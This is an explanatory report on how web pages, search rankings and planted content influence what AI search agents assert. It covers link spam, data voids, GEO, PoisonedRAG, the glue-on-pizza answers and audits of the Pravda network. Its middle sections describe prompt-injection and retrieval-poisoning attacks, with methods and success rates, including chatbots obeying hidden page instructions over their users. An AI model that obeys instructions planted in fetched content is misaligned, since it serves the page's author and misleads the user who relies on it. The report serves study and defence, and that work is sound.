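# How AI Agents' Access to the Web Affects What AI Systems Believe

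## How search engines and AI systems turn web pages into answers

AI systems now search the web on people's behalf. A chatbot with web access looks things up before it answers. An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps toward a goal with tools such as web search, a browser or a payment account. It can also act on what it finds, often before anyone has looked at the sources. This raises the question of what AI systems will be led to accept as true, in addition to the older question of what information exists online. By early 2026, people who study agents were phrasing the new question in roughly those words.

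Ten years ago, a shopper who wanted new earphones would have typed a few words into a search engine, opened three or four of the links, decided that one review read suspiciously like an advertisement, and bought a pair. *Loading… loading… The influence of download time on information search*, a psychology paper, uses the same example to distinguish three things the choice depends on: whether information about the earphones exists online, whether the shopper can find and reach it, and how closely she reads it. Today she can tell an agent to find a good pair for under 100 dollars and order them. Her choice still depends on all three, but the agent now does the finding and reading, so she relies on it to detect fake reviews.

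### Ranking by links

Until about 2023 people who worried about falsehood online worried about what others had published and about what search engines put at the top. The second worry is nearly as old as web search. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, presented Google in 1998 as a university prototype covering at least 24 million pages, and complained that engines which only matched keywords returned too much junk. Their remedy was to treat a link as a citation. A page earns a score, called PageRank, from the pages that link to it:

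PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

T1 to Tn are the pages that link to page A, C(T) is the number of links leaving page T, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. A link from a high-scoring page raises A's score more than a link from a low-scoring one, and a page with many outgoing links passes on less of its score through each. Since every score depends on other scores, a computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing much. Brin and Page pictured a bored surfer who keeps clicking on links and occasionally jumps to a random page; a page's score reflects how often the surfer lands there. Google also associated the words of a link (its "anchor text") with the page it pointed to, because other people often describe a page better than its owner does.

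Ranking pages by their links works as long as people link to pages because they find them useful. Brin and Page wrote that there was "virtually no control over what people can put on the web" and that some companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. They thought a personalised form of PageRank could make deliberate manipulation nearly impossible, which turned out to be optimistic.

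The formula can be exploited because its first term gives every page a score of 0.15, even if nobody links to it. Someone who owns many worthless pages can pool their scores by linking them all to one target. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, call such a collection a spam farm, though it is more commonly known as a link farm. They define spamming as any deliberate action meant to give a page more relevance or importance than its true value justifies. When they wrote, a search for a pharmacy chain on a major search engine returned, as its second result, a page from a site made of thousands of near-identical pages, none useful to someone looking for a pharmacy.

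Respectable firms did it too. *J.C. Penney gets busted juicing its Google results* (Weintraub, 2011) reported that the American department store had bought and traded links on unrelated websites. Google responded quickly. The store ranked first for "living room furniture" at seven in the evening and 68th by nine, according to The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney’s Google search secrets* (2011). Firms had a reason to pay for such links, since an advertising network had found that about 34% of Google's traffic went to the first result, roughly twice the share of the second, according to the same article.

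A "Google bomb" exploited anchor text. When enough people used a phrase to link to an unrelated page, that page rose to the top of the results for the phrase. For years a search for "miserable failure" led to the official biography of George W. Bush. In January 2007 Google changed its analysis of links so that such searches would bring up commentary about the prank instead. Moulton and Carattini (2007) announced the change in *A quick word about Googlebombs*. They put the number of well-known cases at under a hundred and observed that the trick very rarely worked for common queries. It needed a phrase that had no relevant results to compete with the target page.

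### Data voids

That last remark applies to much more than pranks. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) call the general condition a data void, meaning a search term for which relevant material is scarce, absent or deeply problematic. Their clearest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a community of about 500 people in Texas. Search engines reported tens of thousands of results for it, but most of the first page was automatically generated listings of the kind that exist for every American town. Anyone with a new page and a little search optimisation could have reached that first page. On Bing, the Microsoft search engine where Golebiewski worked, users went past the first page in fewer than 3% of queries.

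Sudden news gives manipulators a use for a previously harmless void. Hardly anybody searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had tied the town and the gunman to the left-wing label "Antifa", knowing that search engines had little else to show. Newsweek then ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media. Search pages cut off the attribution, so readers saw only a statement that Antifa was responsible.

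In a revised version of the report, Golebiewski and boyd add two kinds of void. Manipulators create one kind by coining a term, surrounding it with content and only then pushing it into the news. The other kind opens when writers abandon an old term that searchers still use. They see no quick fix, because deleting bad pages leaves the void open for new ones, so someone has to fill it with good material. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that users of search engines at the time were never warned that there was too little information, since designers had built the engines to return something. A search for the earphones can run into a void as easily as a search for a town. A model released last week by an unknown brand may have no independent reviews, only pages that its maker wrote.

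### Search rankings and voters

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tried to measure how far the order of search results changes what people think. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters and published them in 2015; Epstein (2023), in *America's Digital Shield*, reprints the paper alongside his testimony to the US Senate. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, rated them and chose one. They then spent up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine that offered 30 real results on five pages, and answered the same questions again. Everyone within an experiment had the same 30 results, but in different orders. Some people saw results favouring one candidate at the top, others saw results favouring a rival there, and in the four American experiments a control group saw a balanced order.

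The first three experiments, with 102 people each in San Diego, used Australia's 2010 election because Americans would know little about it. The fourth repeated the third online with 2,100 people across the United States. Epstein and Robertson ran the fifth in India during the 2014 parliamentary election, with 2,150 voters who knew the candidates well and had not yet voted.

Epstein and Robertson reported "vote manipulation power", the percentage growth in the number of people who back the candidate that the ranking favours. If x people in the biased groups preferred that candidate before searching and x′ did afterwards, it equals (x′ − x)/x. In the first experiment x was 31 and x′ was 46, so vote manipulation power was 48.4%. It was 63.3% and 36.7% in the next two experiments, 37.1% in the online study and 10.6% in India. In the third experiment they also disguised the bias by replacing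 one high-ranking result with one that favoured the other side, and no participant showed any sign of noticing. Noticing the bias may not have helped people resist it. In the online study, the 120 people who spotted it shifted by 45.0% and the 1,280 who did not shifted by 36.3%, but the first group was small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

Epstein and Robertson estimated the effect on elections by multiplying the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and the manipulation power. If these are 80%, 10% and 25%, a biased ranking could overturn a lead of 2% in a two-way race.

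In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig objects that the measure adds up manipulations that no search engine would carry out together. The Indian figure is the 77 supporters gained across three groups, each steered toward a different candidate, divided by the 728 people who had backed those candidates at the start. Within the separate groups, the favoured candidate gained 29 of 709 participants, 16 of 688 and 32 of 753, which is between 2% and 4%. She is right that the published percentages do not give the share of undecided voters whom a ranking can sway; in a two-way race that share is about half as large. Her objection weakens the estimate of winnable margins less, because each voter who switches sides changes the lead by two votes. The much-quoted shift of 80% comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the online study, and Zweig points out that anyone who checks enough subgroups will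 find an extreme one by chance.

It is also uncertain how well the effect holds outside the experiment. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* cautions that not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates, and that the effect may not be equally strong for all who do. Epstein and Robertson themselves could not rule out that the effect fades within hours.

The effect has held up in later experiments, although Epstein led these as well. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, found a shift of 39.0% in an experiment on the 2015 British election. A banner warning of bias cut the shift to 22.1%, and labels on each result cut it to 13.8%, but only alternating the results between the two sides removed it. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, tested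 topics other than elections. Among people without strong views, they found shifts of 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. These numbers need the same caution, since the 25.0% represents 31 more people out of 246. Still, changing only the order of the same pages shifted opinions, and the shift was smallest among people who already knew the subject. Someone buying earphones from brands she has never heard of is more like the Americans judging Australian politicians than like the Indian voters.

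A ranked list of search results still lets people open the other pages. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested what happens when people are given a single answer. Two of its experiments used the answer boxes that search engines display above their results, and a third used a simulation of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant.

### From a question to an answer with citations

A language model can answer from its parameters, the numbers set by training on a large body of text, or a system around it can first fetch outside text for it to work from. Fetching this text is called retrieval. A search agent is an AI agent that issues web searches, reads the results and writes an answer. For the earphones, it works roughly as follows.

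The model first writes one or more search queries, which need not use the shopper's words. The wording affects the results, since a query that contains a brand name tends to return that brand's own pages. A search service returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet, which is a line or two of text from or about the page. The agent may open some of the pages, or it may open none and rely on the snippets, which carries the risk illustrated by the shortened Newsweek headline. For each page it opens, software typically removes the layout and passes on the text, or only part of the text if the page is long. That text joins the shopper's request and the developer's instructions in the context window, which is the text the model works from while it writes. The model then writes the answer and adds citations, which are links to the pages behind its statements. An agent can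 repeat these steps many times. A deep-research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, may open dozens of pages.

An AI system receives both a laboratory's test report and an advertiser's imitation of one as plain text, without the pop-ups and poor design that might have made a human reader distrust the imitation. A citation tells the shopper where a statement supposedly came from, which is useful if she clicks on it, but it does not guarantee that the statement is true, or even that the cited page supports it.

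AI agents still rely on search engines, so a page that manipulates its way up the rankings reaches them too. In a data void, an agent finds as little reliable information as a person would. An agent can go past the first page of results and check one site against another, which few people do when buying earphones, but reading more pages also makes it more likely to come across a planted one.

### Where a falsehood can lodge

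A false claim about the earphones could be in the model's training data, the text it retrieves, or its stored memory, and how to fix it depends on where it is.

Training data is the text from which a model learns its parameters before anyone uses it. Researchers have been measuring since 2023 how easily planted text gets into this data. A falsehood in it can appear in answers to any user for as long as the model stays in service, with no web address to trace it by. Taking down the original page does not change a model that has already been trained. The developer can train the model further, correct the data for its successor, or supply better text when the model answers, though the model may not follow that text.

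Retrieved text lasts far less time, affecting one answer or conversation before it drops out of the context window. But a falsehood in it returns each time an agent fetches the same page, so it persists for as long as the page stays online and ranks well. It is easy to correct, because the site's owner can fix the page, or the search service can demote or block it, and the next answer will be free of the falsehood. In a data void, though, another page may take the first one's place.

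Stored memory is the notes that some assistants keep between conversations, such as a user's preferences or the conclusions of earlier research. If an agent saves a note that a certain brand has the best battery life, the note remains after the conversation has ended and the web page has gone. When the agent retrieves it six months later, the note may well have lost its source, and it looks like something already settled. If the note is wrong, the error affects only one person or organisation, and deleting the note fixes it at once, provided that somebody knows the note is there.

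### Belief, and the steps from a page to a purchase

This report uses "believes" in a behavioural sense. A system believes a claim, such as one in a fake review, to the extent that it asserts the claim, relies on it or acts on it. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs in the sense that people do, and this definition takes no side. An experimenter can observe what a system writes, which options it keeps and what it orders without settling what, if anything, goes on inside it. The definition also allows for degrees of belief. An agent that attributes a claim to the manufacturer has reported it without asserting it, and an agent may repeat a claim when asked but give it no weight when choosing.

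A planted page has to get through several steps before it does any harm. Exposure means the page is included in the text the system reads. Adoption means the system treats the planted claim as true, or at least plausible, while it works. Endorsement means the final answer presents the claim or product favourably to the user. Action is whatever the agent or the user then does as a result.

The maker of a poor pair of earphones might publish a page about a laboratory test that never took place. Exposure fails if the search service has not indexed the page, if the page ranks below those the agent opens, or if the software cuts off the passage about the test. Adoption fails if the agent reads the passage but discards the result because no other site mentions the laboratory. Endorsement fails if the agent shortlists the earphones but drops them in the final comparison, or lists them with a warning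 that the only evidence comes from the seller. Even a strong recommendation may not lead to a purchase, because the shop may be out of stock, or the agent may have to ask the shopper before it pays and she may refuse because of what she has heard about the brand.

The probabilities of the steps multiply, which matters when interpreting any experiment on the subject. In an invented example, the page reaches the agent in 10% of shopping tasks, the agent adopts the claim in half of those, it endorses the earphones in half of the cases where it adopted the claim, and 80% of endorsements lead to an order. The fake test then sells earphones in 2% of tasks. A researcher who hands the page straight to the same agent would find an attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the system ends by endorsing the planted claim) of 25%, although the rate on the open web would be 2.5%. Both figures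 are correct, but the first leaves out exposure, the chance that the page reaches the agent at all. The opposite mistake is to count how often a planted page appears among an agent's sources and assume that the agent took its contents as true.

The fake laboratory test also differs from a prompt injection, in which a model follows text in outside content as an instruction. For example, the earphone maker might hide a passage on the same web page that tells AI systems to recommend the product. An agent that complies has mistaken the maker's instruction for its user's, and has not weighed any evidence about the earphones. With the fake test, the agent receives no such instruction. It collects claims and draws conclusions from them, as it should, but one of the claims is false.

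One way to tell injection from false evidence is to imagine that the page is honest. If the test had really taken place, recommending the earphones because of it would have been reasonable, but obeying a command from a web page would have been wrong however good the earphones were. The defences therefore differ. Against injection, a developer can at least set the rule that agents must not obey commands in text fetched from the web, even if models do not always follow it. No such rule works against false evidence, because an agent that ignored everything it read would have no reason to search. The agent has to judge which pages to believe, often when the only pages on a subject come from someone with something to sell.

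## 2023 and 2024: chatbots begin to read the web

In early 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are answers that a language model writes above the ordinary search results. People expected access to search to make chatbots more accurate. A model that relies only on its training data has no information about later events, and its answers sometimes include made-up facts. Current web pages would supply the missing information, and citations would let users check the answers. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, thought it evident that users would get information "faster and more accurately". Google's slogan was "Let Google do the googling for you", as Domus reported in *How’s Google’s AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024), and the company promised that nobody would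 have to dig through Reddit threads any more. The model now had to search through pages written by people with many different motives.

### Instructions hidden in pages

The first warning was about prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) tried it on Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's browser.

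In tests where a web page contained hidden instructions, Bing Chat gave wrong summaries, included undisclosed advertising and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. In another test, an instruction on one page to avoid the New York Times changed both what Bing Chat searched for next and how it reported the results. It searched for material against the newspaper and cited an article about Twitter removing the paper's verification badge as evidence that the paper had lost its credibility.

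Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates for these demonstrations. They also kept the pages on their own computers to avoid misleading other users, so no search engine had to find them. A year later Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested a page on the open web. They added a footnote to their laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about their work. The page already ranked near the top in searches for the laboratory. The footnote often led both Bing's chatbot and Perplexity, an AI search engine, to leave out the laboratory's main website, although that site ranked first.

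Researchers have since trained models to give some instructions priority over others. Nestaas and colleagues doubted that this would protect against pages that persuade the model without giving it instructions. Greshake and colleagues had also foreseen that problem, warning that people could flood the internet with disinformation until it dominated the chatbots' summaries.

### Generative engine optimization

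Aggarwal and colleagues sided with website owners. When a chatbot answers a question itself, fewer users visit the pages it drew on, and the owners of those pages have little control over how it presents them. The paper introduced generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that AI systems cite or repeat it.

Owners first needed a way to tell whether they were succeeding. In a list of links, a page's visibility is its rank, but a written answer may cite one page for a single clause and another for three paragraphs. Their main measure therefore counts words and gives more weight to the early ones:

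visibility of page c = [sum over the sentences s that cite c of |s| × e^(−pos(s)/N)] ÷ total words in the answer

Here |s| is the number of words in sentence s, pos(s) is its place in the answer, and N is the number of sentences in the answer. If a sentence cites several pages, its words are divided equally among them. The scores are then rescaled to add up to 100%. If an answer has two sentences of equal length, each citing a different page, the page cited first scores 62% and the other 38%.

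The main test used 1,000 queries. For each query, the researchers took the top five Google results, had a language model rewrite one of the pages, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer from all five. An unedited page scored 19.3%, close to the expected 20%.

| Edit to the page | Visibility (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
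| Improve fluency | 24.7 | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 | +14% |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3 | +10% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5 | +6% |
| Repeat keywords from the query | 17.7 | −8% |

Repeating keywords, an old trick for search engines, lowered visibility. The pattern was similar on Perplexity, where quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1% and repeating keywords lowered it to 21.9%.

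The measure does not account for whether a page's claims are true. In one example, the rewriting model added a claim to a page about robots at work that their involvement had risen by 70% in a decade. The page's visibility rose by 65.5%, and it would have risen by the same amount if the figure were invented.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried editing all five pages at once. When every page cited more sources, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% and the top page lost 30.3%. The researchers saw this as good news for small websites, which struggle to rank well. The result is also to be expected when the total is fixed, because any page's gain has to come from the others.

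The gains have not generalized well. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) retested edits from the 2023 paper on about 1,900 questions and requests for product recommendations, and found the edits largely ineffective. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject area gave a significant improvement, none of them in question answering. Moving a page up the list of documents that the model reads made far more difference than rewriting the page.

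The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Puerto and colleagues measured whether the model cited a page earlier, and a page can take up more of an answer without being cited earlier. But for someone selling earphones, being recommended first is probably worth more than a longer mention further down.

Newer methods learn what a particular system favours instead of applying a fixed set of edits. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that the learned rules consistently beat the older edits, and *E-GEO* (2025) reports the same for shopping. Companies now sell GEO as a service.

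### Five passages among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, asked how much false text it takes to change an answer. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved text. To succeed, a false passage must resemble the question closely enough for the software to fetch it, and must then lead the model to the wrong answer.

Researchers chose 100 factual questions, picked a wrong answer for each, and had GPT-4 write five short passages supporting it. They added these to a database of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. PaLM 2, a Google model, then gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. The rate was 99% with a database of 5.2 million passages and 91% with one of 8.8 million.

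The small share of planted passages, five in 2.7 million, makes the result sound more alarming than it is. The model read only the five passages most similar to the question, and on average 96% of those were planted. In most cases, then, it saw only planted passages, and it had been instructed to answer from what it was given.

The success rate fell when the model also read genuine passages. It was 48% when one of the five passages was planted, 76% with two, and 84% with three. When the model read 50 passages, about five of them planted, it still gave the wrong answer to 41% of the questions from one of the databases. The attack also worked less well on a simple agent that could search several times, with success rates between 52% and 72%.

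Getting a planted passage retrieved mattered as much as making it persuasive. When Zou and colleagues left out the part of each passage that made it resemble the question, the software retrieved only about half of the passages and the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 69%.

The scoring slightly overstated the success rate because it counted any answer that contained the wrong name. One answer counted as a success even though GPT-4 wrote that John Williams had composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, and that in reality Andrew Lloyd Webber had. When people checked the answers by hand, the success rate for GPT-4 dropped from 97% to 92%.

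Later attacks need less text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that planting a single passage per question worked better than earlier attacks. Researchers have since run controlled tests on the search agents of 2026, which are far more capable than PaLM 2.

### Relevance against credibility

A model that reads both honest and false pages has to settle on one side. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied how models do this. They collected questions on which real websites disagree, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find pages arguing each side. From each page they took the passage most relevant to the question.

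They then gave a model two passages, one from each side, and asked it to answer yes or no based only on those texts. They paired each passage with at least five opposing ones and showed each pair in both orders, since models tend to favour one position in the order. A passage's win rate was the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2.

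For all of the five models except GPT-4, the win rate rose strongly with the passage's similarity to the question. Ease of reading and variety of vocabulary made no difference. The researchers also edited the passages and compared each edit with a control edit, which added a polite closing line that should not have made the passage more convincing. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either had no effect or slightly lowered the win rate. Making a passage more obviously about the question raised its win rate substantially, even when the content stayed almost the same.

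This doesn't necessarily contradict the GEO result, in which citing sources raised a page's visibility by 27%. Visibility measures how much of the answer cites a page, and an answer can quote a page at length while disagreeing with its conclusion. The win rate measures which side the answer takes.

Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing individual passages were, and the ratings had little relation to the win rates. So asking a chatbot whether it trusts a page may reveal little about whether it will follow that page.

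The set-up made it hard for the models to judge credibility. They could not see a page's web address, date or headings, and they had to answer yes or no where a careful reader might have said the evidence was mixed. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested how models respond when they are told the source of each claim. When two sources conflicted, models tended to favour governments over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Of the 13 models, 11 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

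Newer models therefore do respond to a source's standing when that information is available to them. The protection this gives depends on where the model gets the source's name, because anyone who writes a false page can put a ministry's name at the top.

### Why every seller has a reason to join in

In their main experiments, Nestaas and colleagues built 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news outlets, and asked AI search engines to recommend something from them. Bing's chatbot recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time when they competed with real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. After the researchers added hidden instructions to the pages, that rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

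Most of these attacks were prompt injections, so they show more about whether chatbots obey instructions than about what they believe. But some needed no instruction. When a chatbot had to choose between plugins (outside services it can call on for things like news or flight times), wildly exaggerated claims in a plugin's description were enough to make the chatbot choose it, though ordinary praise was not.

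They then let several sellers manipulate the search engines at once. With four competing products, each seller did better by manipulating, regardless of what the others did. But when all four manipulated, the search engines recommended each product less often than when none did. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus often declined to recommend anything once it came across several manipulated pages.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. The invented numbers below illustrate it with two earphone makers, A and B, and show how many orders each receives from 100 shopping requests.

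| | B stays honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays honest** | A 40, B 40 | A 15, B 60 |
| **A manipulates** | A 60, B 15 | A 25, B 25 |

Manipulating raises A's orders from 40 to 60 if B stays honest, and from 15 to 25 if B manipulates too. A gains either way, and B faces the same choice, so both manipulate and get 25 orders each instead of 40. The other 50 requests go to a third brand or end without a purchase. The shopper also loses, because the recommendation now depends on which brand manipulated better rather than on the earphones.

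The table also shows how large a penalty, such as the risk that a search engine removes the page, would stop the makers from manipulating. Both still manipulate if the penalty is worth fewer than 10 orders, and neither does if it is worth more than 20. In between, a maker gains from manipulating only if the other is honest, so one may manipulate while the other doesn't.

*E-GEO* offers some evidence that developers can discourage manipulation with little effort. A short instruction telling the shopping model to flag questionable content put overt manipulation at a disadvantage, and automatically optimized product descriptions then became more like ordinary prose. Puerto and colleagues found that even harmless edits help each seller less as more sellers adopt them, since only one product can rank first.

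Manipulation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary search optimization. If shoppers ask for the best and cheapest phone, a page that describes its phone in those words is likely to do well, and traditional search optimization encourages sellers to match customers' words. Nestaas and colleagues noted that a search engine might have to check whether such a claim is true before it could treat it as manipulation.

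### Glue on pizza

The best-known failure of the period came from an old joke on a discussion forum, not from an attacker. Soon after Google's AI Overviews launched in May 2024, it suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post published within weeks of the launch, Google blamed "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums".

Google had good reason to use forums, which are often the best place to find first-hand answers to practical questions. Like those answers, the joke named a problem and offered a remedy, so it was highly relevant in the sense that Wan and colleagues had measured a few months earlier. People on a forum can tell that a suggestion is a joke from the tone, the replies and what they know about glue. AI Overviews removed the sarcasm by restating the suggestion in the same even tone as its other answers.

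Another answer from those weeks recommended eating rocks, and it came from a data void. Hardly anyone had ever asked Google how many rocks to eat, and few serious pages discussed the question. A satirical article did, and a geology software company had republished it on its own website, where it looked more respectable. A data void cannot fully explain the glue answer, because the web has plenty of serious advice about pizza.

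In the same post, Google wrote that AI Overviews generally did not make things up, because the system showed only information backed by top web results. That may well be true, but it would not have prevented the answers about glue and rocks, since a web page backed each one. The rule protects users from claims the model invents, but not from unreliable web pages.

Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on user-generated content (text posted by ordinary users) where it could give misleading advice. It also reported that fewer than one in seven million unique queries had produced an answer that broke its content policies. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, not errors in general. Google gave no error rate in the post, saying only that AI Overviews was about as accurate as the excerpts it already showed above its results.

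In June, AI Overviews again recommended adding glue to pizza, this time citing news reports about the first incident, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI eats its own words, recommends adding glue to pizza again* (2024). Those reports were very relevant to a question about glue and pizza, even though they mocked the advice. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, compared the affair to the old "miserable failure" prank. Unlike that prank, which required many people to link to the same page, the glue advice needed only one person's joke.

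### How a page reaches the model

In the glue case, a working search system found the page by itself, unlike in nearly all the experiments. Greshake and colleagues opened the manipulated pages themselves. Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote pages that Google had already placed in its top five, and Wan and colleagues gave the model its two passages. Nestaas and colleagues mostly told the search engines which website to look at, and for the GitHub test they used a page that already ranked well.

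Zou and colleagues came closest to testing exposure, since their passages had to compete with millions of others. But they put the passages into the database themselves, and the software ranked them only by similarity to the question. A web search engine also considers links and tries to filter out spam.

All of these experiments therefore left out exposure, which is how often a planted page reaches the model. If the page reached the model in half of searches, the 48% success rate for one planted passage among five could mean a wrong answer in 24% of searches. If it reached the model in one search in a thousand, the wrong answer would appear in about one search in 2,000. In 2024 nobody knew which was closer to the truth. The difference matters because a page's position strongly affected the results of Puerto and colleagues.

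There is probably no single answer, because a false page competes with far fewer pages in a data void than on a popular subject. The experiments may also have exaggerated the effect of exposure, because they hid web addresses from the models or told them to rely on the passages supplied.

Fixing in advance what the model would read let researchers see the effect of a change to a page without the search results also changing. Most work on GEO still does this, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). The alternative was to publish false pages on the live web and wait for search engines to find them, as some people were doing by 2026, but this could have misled real users.

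## 2025 and 2026: whether propaganda sites change chatbot answers

By early 2025, several groups suspected a Russian operation, the Pravda network, of publishing false pages for chatbots to find. The network consists of about 150 websites that pose as news outlets but do hardly any reporting of their own. They translate stories from pro-Kremlin sources in bulk and republish them. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how this keeps material from outlets sanctioned by the European Union in circulation.

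The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) attributes the count to the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. Researchers had long been puzzled that few people read the articles, according to a column republished as QOSHE's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the articles were meant for machines. Publishing large amounts of text so that language models will repeat a chosen narrative became known as LLM grooming.

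The inference is plausible but indirect. Copying and translating by machine cost so little that propagandists may publish huge amounts for few readers without aiming to influence chatbots. Some propagandists certainly had that aim in mind. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". He was describing a hope and gave no measurement.

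Grooming could work through training data or through retrieval, and news reports did not clearly distinguish the two. The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions only training data, whereas the company behind the research described an attempt to infiltrate the chatbots' "retrieved data". It is hard to tell from a chatbot's answers which route a false claim took, so researchers have separately searched training data for Pravda text.

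A chatbot can cite a Pravda story while rejecting its claim, or repeat the claim without citing anything. A citation is evidence of exposure, meaning that the page reached the system. Repeating the claim as fact is endorsement. Debunking it is neither adoption nor endorsement, even if the answer links to the page. Much of the argument since 2025 comes from people comparing a rate for one of these, such as exposure, with a rate for another, such as endorsement.

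### A third of answers or a twentieth

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) started the dispute by reporting that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in 33% of their answers. Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and sells reliability ratings for news sources. They asked the chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and did neither in 18.2%. Some of the answers that debunked a story still cited the network's pages.

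NewsGuard had found nearly the same rate in 2024 with a different set of Russian sites, which posed as local news outlets. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* describes that audit, in which ten chatbots repeated false stories in a third of their answers to nearly 600 prompts. Because the rates were so similar for two different networks, they may reflect how NewsGuard questioned the chatbots as much as the influence of either network. Alongside the 2025 audit, NewsGuard also began selling a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations. This commercial interest doesn't make the audit wrong, but it is a reason to want to see the full method.

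Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, complained that NewsGuard had not published its scoring rules or all of its prompts, and ran their own test on 22 April 2025. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, which produced 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned false claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five closely followed details that appeared only in Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

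The chatbots supported the false claim in 21 answers (5%) and cited a Pravda site in 34 (8%). They used a Pravda link to support a false claim in only four answers. In about two-thirds of the other answers that cited the network, the chatbot warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with known disinformation. In the remaining third, it presented the Pravda story as one of a number of "conflicting reports". Alyukov and colleagues did not count those answers as support, but a false story gains some credibility when a chatbot treats it as one side of a dispute.

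Based on its published rate of 13.5% in both cities, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, but Copilot made almost all the citations of the Pravda network. Most of the false answers were therefore not based on a Pravda link. They may have come from other websites, training data or guesswork.

All 34 citations came in answers to the narrow prompts, and the three prompts about well-known falsehoods produced none. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced citations in answers to every kind of question. They conclude that the chatbots had run into data voids and used whatever sources they found.

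The pattern fits a data void, but it does not rule out grooming. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting any of them, and the effect on someone who asks about an obscure subject is the same whether or not the network intended it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular gaps, but they think a network with that aim would concentrate on obscure subjects instead of copying everything.

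The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 416 answers came from asking four chatbots the same 13 prompts eight times each, and the repeated answers mostly agreed. For three of the chatbots, answers to the same prompt differed on whether they supported the false claim in only 3–4% of cases, compared with 17% for Gemini.

### How the design of an audit changes the rate

Alyukov and colleagues attribute much of the gap between 33% and 5% to NewsGuard's prompts, which they describe as obscure and designed to evade safety filters. This is probably only part of the explanation. Their study used five of NewsGuard's prompts, which produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 false answers in the study had been among them, the rate would have been 13%. The rest of the gap must come from NewsGuard's other prompts, the six chatbots that only NewsGuard tested, changes to the chatbots between the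 two tests, or the scoring.

They object that NewsGuard's scoring counted false claims that a chatbot repeated together with claims it flagged as disinformation. But NewsGuard had a separate category for debunking. The disagreement is probably about borderline answers, in which a chatbot retells the story and adds a doubt at the end. Outsiders cannot settle it without the scoring rules.

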